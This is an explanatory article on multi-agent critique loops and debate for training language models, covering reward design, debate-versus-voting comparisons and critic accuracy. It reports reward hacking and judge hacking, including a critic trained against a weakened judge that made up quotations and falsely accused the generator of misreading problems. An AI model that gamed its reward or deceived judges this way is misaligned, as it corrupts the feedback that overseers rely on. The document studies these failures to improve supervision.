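# Multi-Agent Critique Loops for Improving Language Models

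## What a critique loop is and how it produces a training signal

In a critique loop, one language model (a program like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) comments on another model's answer, and the comment is used to revise the answer, to train one of the models, or both. For training, developers can turn the comments into training material or into a score that the model is trained to increase. The two models are often copies of the same program, and in the simplest loops one model fills every role.

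Developers build these loops partly to improve quality, since a first draft often contains mistakes that a second look would catch, and a loop automates that second look. They also build them for supervision, because models now produce work that people struggle to check, and a critic can point out faults they would have missed. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, on the hypothesis that confirming a flaw takes less skill than finding it. When evaluating summaries of short texts, people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

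### Generator, critic, judge and validator

The generator is the model whose answers the loop is meant to improve. Papers also call it the actor, proposer, policy or prover. The critic comments on the generator's answer or objects to it. A judge, either a model or a person, decides whether the answer is right or which side won an argument. A validator also decides whether an answer is right, but does so by running a test or looking up a fact.

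Much of what follows depends on the difference between a judge and a validator. A judge reads arguments, so even a bad one can change its verdict, while a validator's result doesn't depend on arguments.

One model can play several roles. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Google model to solve mathematics problems under one prompt and to argue against those solutions under another. A smaller model, which the training did not change, acted as judge.

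Criticism also involves several separate tasks. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to tell whether an answer has a flaw, describe the flaw, judge whether a given critique is valid, and rewrite the answer in light of the critique. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten summary places the kingdom in Minecraft. A loop can fail at any of these tasks. A critic may correctly judge that an answer is flawed but name the wrong flaw, or a generator may receive a correct critique but rewrite the answer badly.

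### Three uses of a critique

The most direct use of the comment is revision, where the generator rewrites its answer and the user gets the new version. Neither model changes, so the next question needs the same extra calls.

A developer can also use the revisions as training data. If a revision is better than the draft, the developer can train the generator to produce something like it on the first try, without a critic.

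Finally, a critique can help set a reward, the score that training pushes upward. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, no model revises the solution after the critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives $1-r$. If six votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the same work, that they keep only the generator's first response at deployment, so the critic is used only in training.

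*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) combines all three uses in one loop, for creative writing and research reports. The generator drafts a response, the critic writes several critiques of it, and the generator revises the original draft separately for each critique. A judge model then scores every sequence of instruction, draft, critique and revision from 1 to 10, and those scores are used to train the critic. The updated critic writes new critiques, and the revisions that improve on their drafts are used to train the generator. The cycle then repeats with both updated models. This is called co-training, because the generator and critic are updated in the same training run and each adapts to the other.

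### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something assigns that output a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The method is attractive because nobody has to write out the right answer, but the results depend heavily on how good the scores are.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one such algorithm. It samples a group of $N$ outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and compares it with the group's average:

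$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and the advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly training raises that output's probability, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose four critiques earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four critiques earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Kim and colleagues use GRPO to train their critic. Since every critique in a group concerns the same draft and goes to the same generator, differences in reward should mostly reflect the critiques, though partly chance in the revisions.

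Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from pairs instead of scores. Each pair holds a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$ for the same prompt. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an output $y$, divided by the probability that a frozen copy from before the update gives to it. Training widens the gap

$$\Delta = \log \rho(y^+) - \log \rho(y^-)$$

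A larger $\Delta$ means that the preferred output has become more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. A critique loop produces such pairs as a by-product, with the revision as the preferred output and the draft as the rejected one. Kim and colleagues train their generator this way.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a known answer or an automatic test, such as an answer key in mathematics or unit tests for code. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI judge instead, so it can also reward work that has no answer key, such as an essay. This makes it usable for almost any task, but it passes the judge's errors on to the model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts human feedback, which is noisy but has little systematic bias,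 with AI feedback, which is consistent but can repeat the same errors.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge that approves a wrong answer teaches the generator that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward the generator deserved.

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in that reward while true quality stalls or falls. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, describes a mild case. A model trained too long against a harmlessness score from AI feedback began adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Exploiting a judge's errors is usually called judge hacking, and either the generator or the critic can do it.

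### One bug, two critics, three ways to pay

Suppose the generator has to write a function that returns the median of a list. Its code sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. For [3, 1, 2] it returns 2, which is right. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, but the median is 2.5.

An accurate critic reports that the function fails on lists of even length, where it should average the two middle values. A critic that invents flaws falsely reports that the function fails on negative numbers because sorting puts them in the wrong order. Each critic's reward depends on the criteria the developer has chosen.

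| The critic earns its reward if... | Accurate critic | Inventing critic |
|---|---|---|
| the revised code passes the tests | Paid. The generator averages the two middle values and the tests pass. | Not paid. The generator adds needless code for negative numbers, and [1, 2, 3, 4] still gives 3. |
| a validator confirms the fault | Paid. Running the function on [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 3, not 2.5. | Not paid. Running it on [−5, −1, −3] gives −3, which is correct. |
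| the critique persuades a judge | Paid, if the judge follows the argument. | Paid, if the judge believes it. |

Only the judge can directly reward an invented fault. The other two arrangements have different weaknesses, which a builder will quickly encounter.

Rewarding critics based on the revised code can credit the wrong cause. The generator may reread its code and fix the even-length bug unprompted, which rewards the critic that invented a bug for a comment that contributed nothing. The generator can also follow the accurate critic's advice but round the average down, returning 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so that critic gets no reward. GRPO removes part of the problem, because if the generator fixes the bug under every critique, every critique gets the same reward and hence no advantage. It doesn't help when the generator fixes the bug only half the time.

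*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) accepts this kind of noise and rewards critiques by how much the revisions improve. Kim and colleagues use a judge to check whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, and whether that aspect improved. This ties the reward more closely to the critique, but it also brings back a judge that a critic could learn to fool. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics both to tell right answers from wrong ones and to give helpful feedback.

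A validator needs the fault stated in a form it can check, such as "fails on [1, 2, 3, 4]" rather than "is hard to read." It also needs a trustworthy source for the correct output, because if the critic could supply its own expected values, any fault it claimed could pass the check. Unless the developer adds some measure of importance, the critic gets the same reward for an obscure fault as for a serious one.

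Rewarding critics for persuading the judge becomes a bigger problem as the generator improves. Suppose the generator fixes the median function. An accurate critic now has nothing to report, and if its reward is $1-r$, that reward falls as the judge more reliably approves the correct code. A critic that invents flaws can still get some reward whenever the judge believes it. Training therefore favours inventing flaws when there are no real ones left to report.

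Kenton and colleagues saw roughly this. They instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by late training. A critic with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way. When they weakened the judge, the critic began making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. How often such claims succeed depends on how the judge handles them. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that treat a critic's statement as a claim to verify from judges that treat it as testimony to summarise. A judge that worked through [−5, −1, −3] by hand would not reward the critic for its invented claim.

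A cooperative critic is rewarded when its comments are accurate or when the generator's revised answer is better. An adversarial critic is rewarded when the generator's answer is found wrong or loses. An adversarial critic can still be honest, since inventing faults earns it nothing if a sound validator must confirm each fault before it is rewarded.

### Where these loops came from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the adversarial version before language models could argue well enough to try it. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The agents revealed single pixels to a classifier that could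 see only a few, and with six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The cooperative strand took shape in 2022. Saunders and colleagues designed their critics for human evaluators to use, as OpenAI later did with CriticGPT, which critiques code. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had a model criticise its own harmful replies against a written principle and then revise them. They trained on the revisions and then ran the round of RLAIF described above. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For the larger models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. An improved revision is therefore poor evidence of a good critique, and the median example has the same problem when the tests set the reward.

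A year later, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) dropped the training. One model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but by at most 0.2 points in mathematics. The feedback was at fault, because ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of the mathematics answers. When an outside source revealed whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics exceeded five points. So the models could make some use of knowing that an answer was wrong, but they couldn't reliably detect this themselves.

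### Two procedures called debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that is also called debate but has little else in common with Irving and colleagues' proposal. Several copies of a model answer the same question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes an updated one, and the exchange repeats for a few rounds. In one example, about counting gems in a treasure chest, one copy answers 225 and another answers 595, which is correct. After reading the other's work, the mistaken copy changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 85%, compared with 77% for a single answer and 81% for a majority vote without discussion.

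In peer debate, several models read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. In judged debate, a generator and a critic, or two debaters, argue before a judge that decides the outcome. Judged debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and no critic replies.

Judged debate penalises a debater for switching to a better answer, whereas peer debate relies on such switches. Irving and colleagues illustrate judged debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice may object that the passport needed for Bali will not arrive in time, but she loses if she switches to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Peer debate is meant to produce a better answer immediately, though Du and colleagues note that its outputs could also serve as training data. Judged debate is meant to produce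 a reliable verdict, which can then act as a reward.

Researchers have used the word "debate" for both. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a line of work on supervision with a judge and a newer line, sometimes called multi-agent deliberation, in which models exchange reasoning to reach better answers. Elasky and colleagues also distinguish debate before a judge from round-robin discussion with majority voting.

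Some designs fall in between. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) has agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the exchange, but the judge's task is to extract a final solution. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Of the 151 designs in those studies, 52.3% left the decision to the group and 39.1% to a judge, so readers can't identify the procedure a paper tested from the presence of a judge alone. Their own definition excludes self-reflection by a single model, such as Self-Refine, and one-way feedback without discussion, such as a critic that comments once and gets no reply.

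## Deciding whether critique beats giving one model the same compute

A critique loop needs extra model calls. A developer could instead use that compute to have one model reason for longer, or to sample several answers from it and take the most common one. If accuracy is the goal, a loop is worth building only when it is more accurate than these simpler designs with the same compute.

### How often a critique has to help

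Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the loop corrects, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the loop is

$$a(1-h) + (1-a)f$$

This is higher than $a$ only when $a$ is below $f/(f+h)$. Suppose a loop corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, so the break-even point is 0.75. A generator that starts at 0.70 then rises to 0.72, but one that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.84 because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. A loop that helped an older model can therefore harm its successor, unless $f$ and $h$ improve as well.

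### Three answers for the price of one revision

A draft, a critique and a revision take three calls. The same three calls could produce three separate answers and a majority vote, a method known as self-consistency. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right with probability 0.70, the vote is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.784$$

The loop above reached an accuracy of only 0.72. To match the vote while still spoiling 10% of right answers, it would have to correct 51% of wrong ones. If it spoiled none, it would have to correct only 28%. Right answers are more than twice as common as wrong ones at this starting accuracy, so a builder gains more from reducing false alarms (reported faults that aren't there) than from catching a few more real faults.

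The vote's advantage shrinks when the errors are correlated. Copies of one model often misread a question in the same way. Suppose that on half of the questions all three copies give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. The vote adds nothing on those questions, and overall accuracy is 0.742. If the model fails the same 30% of questions on every attempt, voting leaves it at 0.70. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the loss as an effective number of voters in their bound on the vote's error:

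$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of voters and $\rho$ is the correlation between their answers. Three voters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent voters.

Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. An accuracy of 0.40 can be enough when there are many possible answers, because the wrong votes are spread across different answers. If there are only two possible answers, taking the majority of three votes lowers accuracy from 0.40 to 0.352.

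### What peer debate costs

Most of the evidence from equal-compute comparisons concerns peer debate, the procedure from Du and colleagues in which models read one another's answers and revise their own. The $N$ models revise for $T$ rounds and then vote, so an ordinary majority vote is peer debate with $T=0$.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give each model a typical prompt, which asks it to use the other models' opinions "carefully as additional advice" when revising its own. They also test a sparse version of debate, in which each model sees only some of the others' opinions, and a centralised version, in which one model combines the answers in each round.

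The procedure needs $N(T+1)$ answers, so five models and two rounds take fifteen. The models must also read one another's work, which often runs to thousands of tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text and cost). Motger and colleagues found that most designs share a few features, such as having every model read every other model's full text and then taking a vote. They also found that researchers adopted these features by convention, without comparing them with alternatives. The results below mostly concern this design.

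### Peer debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models. Voting pooled only the five first answers, so debate used at least three times as many model calls. Voting still scored higher on average. With Qwen, voting scored 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a single answer 72.0%. With Llama, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

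Much of Qwen's gap comes from one arithmetic benchmark, on which the vote scored 99% and a five-round debate scored 67%. Without that benchmark, Qwen's vote and its two-round debate are level at about 73%, while Llama's vote stays about two points ahead. Debate did slightly better than the vote on some tests, including professional medicine with Qwen. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two benchmarks and found no advantage for debate on either.

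*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) equalised the budget by comparing three small models debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points above a single answer on three benchmarks, but it did not beat the vote on any task, and the vote was 2.3 points ahead on commonsense questions. Almost all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

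*Think More or Read More?* (2026) covered many more budgets. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 matched settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The paper's explanation is that reading uses up tokens that a model could have used for reasoning. Consistent with this, the gap was widest under tight budgets and nearly disappeared under loose ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison using one 7-billion-parameter model, concluded that more elaborate structures don't consistently improve reasoning.

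Debate can be well worth the extra compute on some questions even when its average benefit is small. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly outperformed voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. A developer who could predict which questions would gain would run debate only on those. The break-even formula supports this policy, since a loop helps most where first answers are likely to be wrong. The study's controller, which used three votes to decide whether to run debate, could identify questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful.

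Voting needs answers that can match, so it doesn't work for tasks like essay writing, where two good answers will never be identical. Choi and colleagues tried debate on 30 news summaries and found that scores for overlap with reference summaries barely changed. *RedDebate* (2025) reports a better result for safety, with three turns of debate leaving fewer errors than one model criticising itself with the same number of output tokens. That comparison favours several models over one, but it doesn't rule out that a simpler method, such as sampling several responses and asking a judge to pick the safest, would do as well.

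### Why discussion may leave expected accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for their results. In their model, each agent (each copy in the debate) holds a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. When it reads $n$ answers, it adds one unit of weight to an answer for each time that answer appears. Let $S$ be the agent's total weight before reading, $p$ the share on the right answer, and $c$ the number of right answers among the $n$. The new share is

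$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{pS + c}{S + n}$$

If all the agents are identical, each of the $n$ answers is right with probability $p$, so the expected value of $c$ is $np$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p$$

Suppose an agent has a total weight of 10, with 7 on the right answer, and reads five answers. On average, 3.5 of them are right, so the share of its weight on the right answer becomes 10.5/15, which is still 0.70. If all five are right, the share rises to 0.80, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.53. The share can drift up or down in individual debates, but its average over many debates stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their five agents barely changed from round to round.

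The theorem concerns each agent's accuracy. The accuracy of the group's final vote can still fall, because discussion makes the agents' answers more alike. If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they talk until they always agree, and each is still right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. This would explain how debate could do worse than a vote over the agents' first answers.

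The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This holds when identical agents all read one another. It fails when a weak model and a strong one read each other, because the weak model's expected accuracy then rises and the strong one's falls. Choi and colleagues extend the proof to such mixed groups by showing that the expected value of a weighted combination of the agents' accuracies stays the same.

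The other assumption matters more for critique: agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasoning behind them. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption by letting each agent add further weight after judging the arguments for itself. Let $m$ be the weight it adds in this way, and let $\delta$ be the amount by which the part that goes to the right answer is expected to exceed $mp$. If $C$ is all the weight added in the round, from critique and peers together, then

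$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = p + \frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

In the earlier example, suppose the agent adds 5 units from its own critique and puts 4.5 of them on the right answer. Repeating its existing view would have put 3.5 there, so $\delta$ is 1. With another 5 units from its peers, the expected share rises from 0.70 to 0.75. A second round with the same $\delta$ adds only about 0.03, because the total weight has grown. If bad arguments sway the agent more than good ones, $\delta$ is negative and discussion lowers the expected share.

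Real models do more in a debate than count each other's answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, answers changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong in every setting. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. The result that debate leaves accuracy unchanged is therefore too pessimistic for these models, but nine independent votes still did as well as their debates.

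Choi and colleagues also changed the rules so that right answers would survive discussion. In one version, agents that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's score on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3% after five rounds, but it required knowing the right answer. A validator could identify right answers for some tasks, though a fair test would let the vote's independent answers use the same validator. A more practical rule made agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and another had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, averaging up to about 76%, but neither passed the 76.9% that Qwen reached by voting without discussion.

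### Peer debate against one model that thinks for longer

Current models can spend thousands of tokens on reasoning before they answer, so another natural comparison is with one model that reasons for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave each system the same cap on thinking tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions that required several linked facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace.

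Their debate split the cap between two models, which answered separately and then criticised each other's answers before another call combined the results. In their ensemble, several models answered separately and a judge chose one answer, rather than the majority vote deciding. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single model | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
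|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate was clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, a cap too small for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single model had the best average, although its lead had almost disappeared by 5,000. Results differed widely between models. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, the DeepSeek model scored 40.7% alone and 31.5% with debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.3% alone and 44.4% with debate.

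Part of Gemini's result seems to come from how little it thinks when working alone. The token budgets were caps, so models could stop early. Under a 1,000-token cap, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than 300 thinking tokens as a single model and about twice as many in a pipeline that passed the question through several steps. Tran and Kiela therefore also prompted the single model to list possible interpretations before answering. At the 5,000-token cap, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue from 41.9% to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% it reached with debate. A builder who sees a gain from debate should try a similar prompt before adding a second model.

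Tran and Kiela support their results with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ everything the single model can see, and $M$ the messages that agents derive from it, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from. The theorem compares ideal readers, however, and real models miss things in plain sight. It would equally imply that a model gains nothing by writing out its working, since the working adds no information to the question. A critic that reads the same text may still help by doing more computation on it.

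The theorem suggests that extra agents might help when a single model uses its input badly. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B and a cap of 1,000 tokens by corrupting the input text. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones or with blanks, the multi-step pipeline outperformed the single model. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce the same reversal. They ran this test only on the pipeline, so it is unknown whether debate would do equally well on corrupted text.

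### Correcting one's own reasoning

The loop that uses the least compute has only the generator, which rereads its own answer and tries to improve it. Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to do this without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell. Self-Refine had already shown a similar problem in mathematics, where the model approved almost all of its own answers. In the break-even formula, $f$ was close to zero, and any change to a right answer was a loss.

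Small models still have this problem. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RLVR to solve mathematics problems, then had copies of it debate using reflection prompts from Huang and colleagues. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.3% after one round. Training that rewarded only correct answers to fresh questions had evidently not taught the model when to leave an answer unchanged.

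*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that models did substantially better after revising their own answers in isolation for three rounds than with a single attempt. On a set of hard exam questions, they also matched or exceeded models that debated. Most of the gain from debate in that study therefore came from trying again rather than from reading other models' answers. However, *Think More or Read More?* found that the accuracy of self-refinement collapsed faster than that of debate as rounds accumulated. Self-refinement spends tokens each round on rereading the last draft, and it has no vote to compensate.

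Newer reasoning models also do some of this correction before they give an answer. When Tran and Kiela read the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B, they found the models backtracking and rechecking the question's conditions before reaching correct answers. A separate round of self-correction then starts from a draft the model has already revised, so fewer easy mistakes are left to fix.

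### Training models to use one another's answers

In most of these tests, researchers took models trained to work alone and placed them in a discussion. A reasonable reply is that using a peer's argument is a skill, and that training can teach it. Several projects have tried. Some of them use "critic" for a model that reads earlier answers and then writes its own, so its critique counts only through the answer it settles on. (Critics that earn their reward from another model's revision are a separate approach, covered later.)

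*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes three generators and three critics from copies of one model. The generators answer, the critics revise over further rounds, and the final majority answer becomes the label. Each generator then trains on its own first answers that match the label. Each critic trains on its own sequences of answers that end at the label, including some that started wrong, so that it learns to correct errors, and some that started right, so that it learns to keep good answers.

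After one cycle of training on 500 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 60.6% on competition mathematics, compared with 55.7% for debate without training and 51.4% for a vote. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, reached 58.8% after one cycle and 66.0% after five. When Subramaniam and colleagues repeatedly trained a single model on the same kind of data, its accuracy peaked after one cycle and then declined as its answers became more uniform. The separate copies kept giving varied answers, which voting depends on. One weakness is that the training labels come from the majority answer, so when the majority agrees on a wrong answer, the models are trained on it.

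These gains don't show whether debate beats voting when both use the same compute. The vote used three answers, while debate used at least twice as many, as well as summaries of them. When no answer had a majority, which will happen often in mathematics, the vote picked one at random. These conditions may partly explain why untrained debate beat voting here but lost to it in Choi and colleagues' tests, where five models voted.

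Liu and colleagues instead train one model for both jobs, using Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). The model answers a question eight times, and SDRL marks each attempt against an answer key. SDRL then selects two of the attempts. The more successful version of the method picks one attempt for each of the two most common answers. SDRL shows the model both attempts, presenting one as its own earlier answer and the other as a peer's. The model must identify where they conflict, work out which steps are wrong, and either defend its answer or switch. SDRL marks this second response against the answer key too, and trains the model on both stages. Since the reward depends on a known answer, a persuasive but wrong critique gets no reward.

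The next table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The ordinary models had standard RLVR training, and the debates used five copies of a model and one round. The last column comes from a separate evaluation, which used voting over independent answers from the SDRL model, with four answers on MATH500 and 32 on the other three benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary: vote of 5 | Ordinary: debate | SDRL: vote of 5 | SDRL: debate | SDRL: larger vote |
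|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

Training made discussion more useful. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.6 points by debating before SDRL and gained 4.9 afterwards. More training alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a 4-billion-parameter model with a reduced SDRL budget still debated better than the fully trained ordinary one. But a debate takes ten answers, twice as many as a vote of five, so the fair comparison is a vote over about ten answers, or a few more to match the compute the debate uses for reading. Liu and colleagues don't report one. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% with a vote over four answers and 88.2% with the ten-answer debate. SDRL may be most valuable for improving first answers.

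Before SDRL, a round of debate changed 5.8% of the 4-billion-parameter model's MATH500 answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. After SDRL, the figures were 6.1% and 4.9%. Liu and colleagues don't say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all answers, $h$ fell from about 0.09 to 0.06 while $f$ stayed near 0.34, which raises the break-even accuracy from about 0.79 to 0.85. The model starts at around 0.82, so debate went from lowering the accuracy of individual answers to raising it. The accuracy of the group's vote still fell from 87.0% to 85.9% after the discussion, as one would expect if the five copies had become more alike.

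Long wrong arguments are another possible cause. One MATH500 problem asked for a simplification of $(-k+4)+(-2+3k)$, which is $2k+2$. One of the five copies went on to find the coefficient of $k$, which the problem didn't ask for, and answered 2. In later rounds, more copies switched to the wrong answer and wrote long arguments for it. Wrong answers initially averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model writes little when it recalls the answer to an easy problem, so long mistaken reasoning makes up most of what the copies read. They show a correlation but did not test the cause. Summaries could reduce the imbalance. Subramaniam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 60.6% on competition mathematics when agents read summaries of one another's answers, and 51.7% when they read the full text.

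SDRL's benefit was also smaller outside mathematics. On four tests of commonsense, medicine and human preferences, the mathematics-trained 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 0.2 points from debate, while the ordinary model lost 1.2. Both models got worse at news summaries with each round of debate.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, concentrate on the critic's reward. They train three generators and three critics from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adjusting only small add-on sets of weights. A critic that reads three right answers can be right by copying, so they subtract the generators' success from its score. Leaving out a small bonus for brevity, the critic's advantage is

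$$A = 2(r - g)$$

where $r$ is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $g$ is the share of generators that were right. A critic that is right when all three generators were wrong gets +2. It gets 0 for agreeing with three right answers and −2 for abandoning them.

The trained system averaged 41.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.9% when untrained copies filled the same six roles. The subtraction may have contributed little, because critics trained with an ordinary GRPO advantage scored 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance. The trained critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the untrained copies.

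The trained generators scored 36.7% on their own, so the second round added 5.2 points. But the full procedure generates about 33,800 tokens per question, roughly ten times as many as a single answer. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared it with voting over about ten independent answers, which would use the same inference budget.

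## Teaching a critic to find real faults and not invent them

A critic that misses faults leaves wrong answers uncorrected, and one that invents faults may lead the generator to spoil right answers. Training that reduces one of these errors often increases the other, so a builder has to measure both.

### Measuring what a critique gets right

A critic's precision is the share of the faults it reports that are real, and its recall is the share of the real faults that it reports. Suppose the median function from earlier has two faults: it returns the wrong value for lists of even length, and it crashes on an empty list. The critic reports that the function fails on lists of even length, on negative numbers and on repeated values. Only the first claim is true, so precision is 1/3. The critic reported one of the two real faults, so recall is 1/2.

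*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies these measures to free text by splitting a critique into its smallest separate claims. Precision is the share of those claims that GPT-4 judges true. Recall is the share of claims in a reference critique that GPT-4 also finds in the critique under test. These individual checks agreed with human labels 85% to 89% of the time. But GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques, so a fault it had overlooked could not count towards recall. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same two measures with human critiques as the reference.

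The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers on which the critic reports a fault. It differs from precision, the share of the critic's rejections that are correct, which also depends on how many answers are flawed. Suppose a critic catches 30% of flawed answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 answers are flawed, it rejects 150 flawed answers and 25 sound ones, so 86% of its rejections are correct. If the generator improves until only 100 are flawed, the same critic rejects 30 flawed answers and 45 sound ones, so only 40% of its rejections are correct.

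A critic can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Much of the evidence on this comes from mathematical proofs, where researchers usually call the critic a verifier. A verifier describes a proof's faults and gives a verdict, so it acts as both critic and judge. It isn't a validator, because a plausible argument can mislead it. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis.

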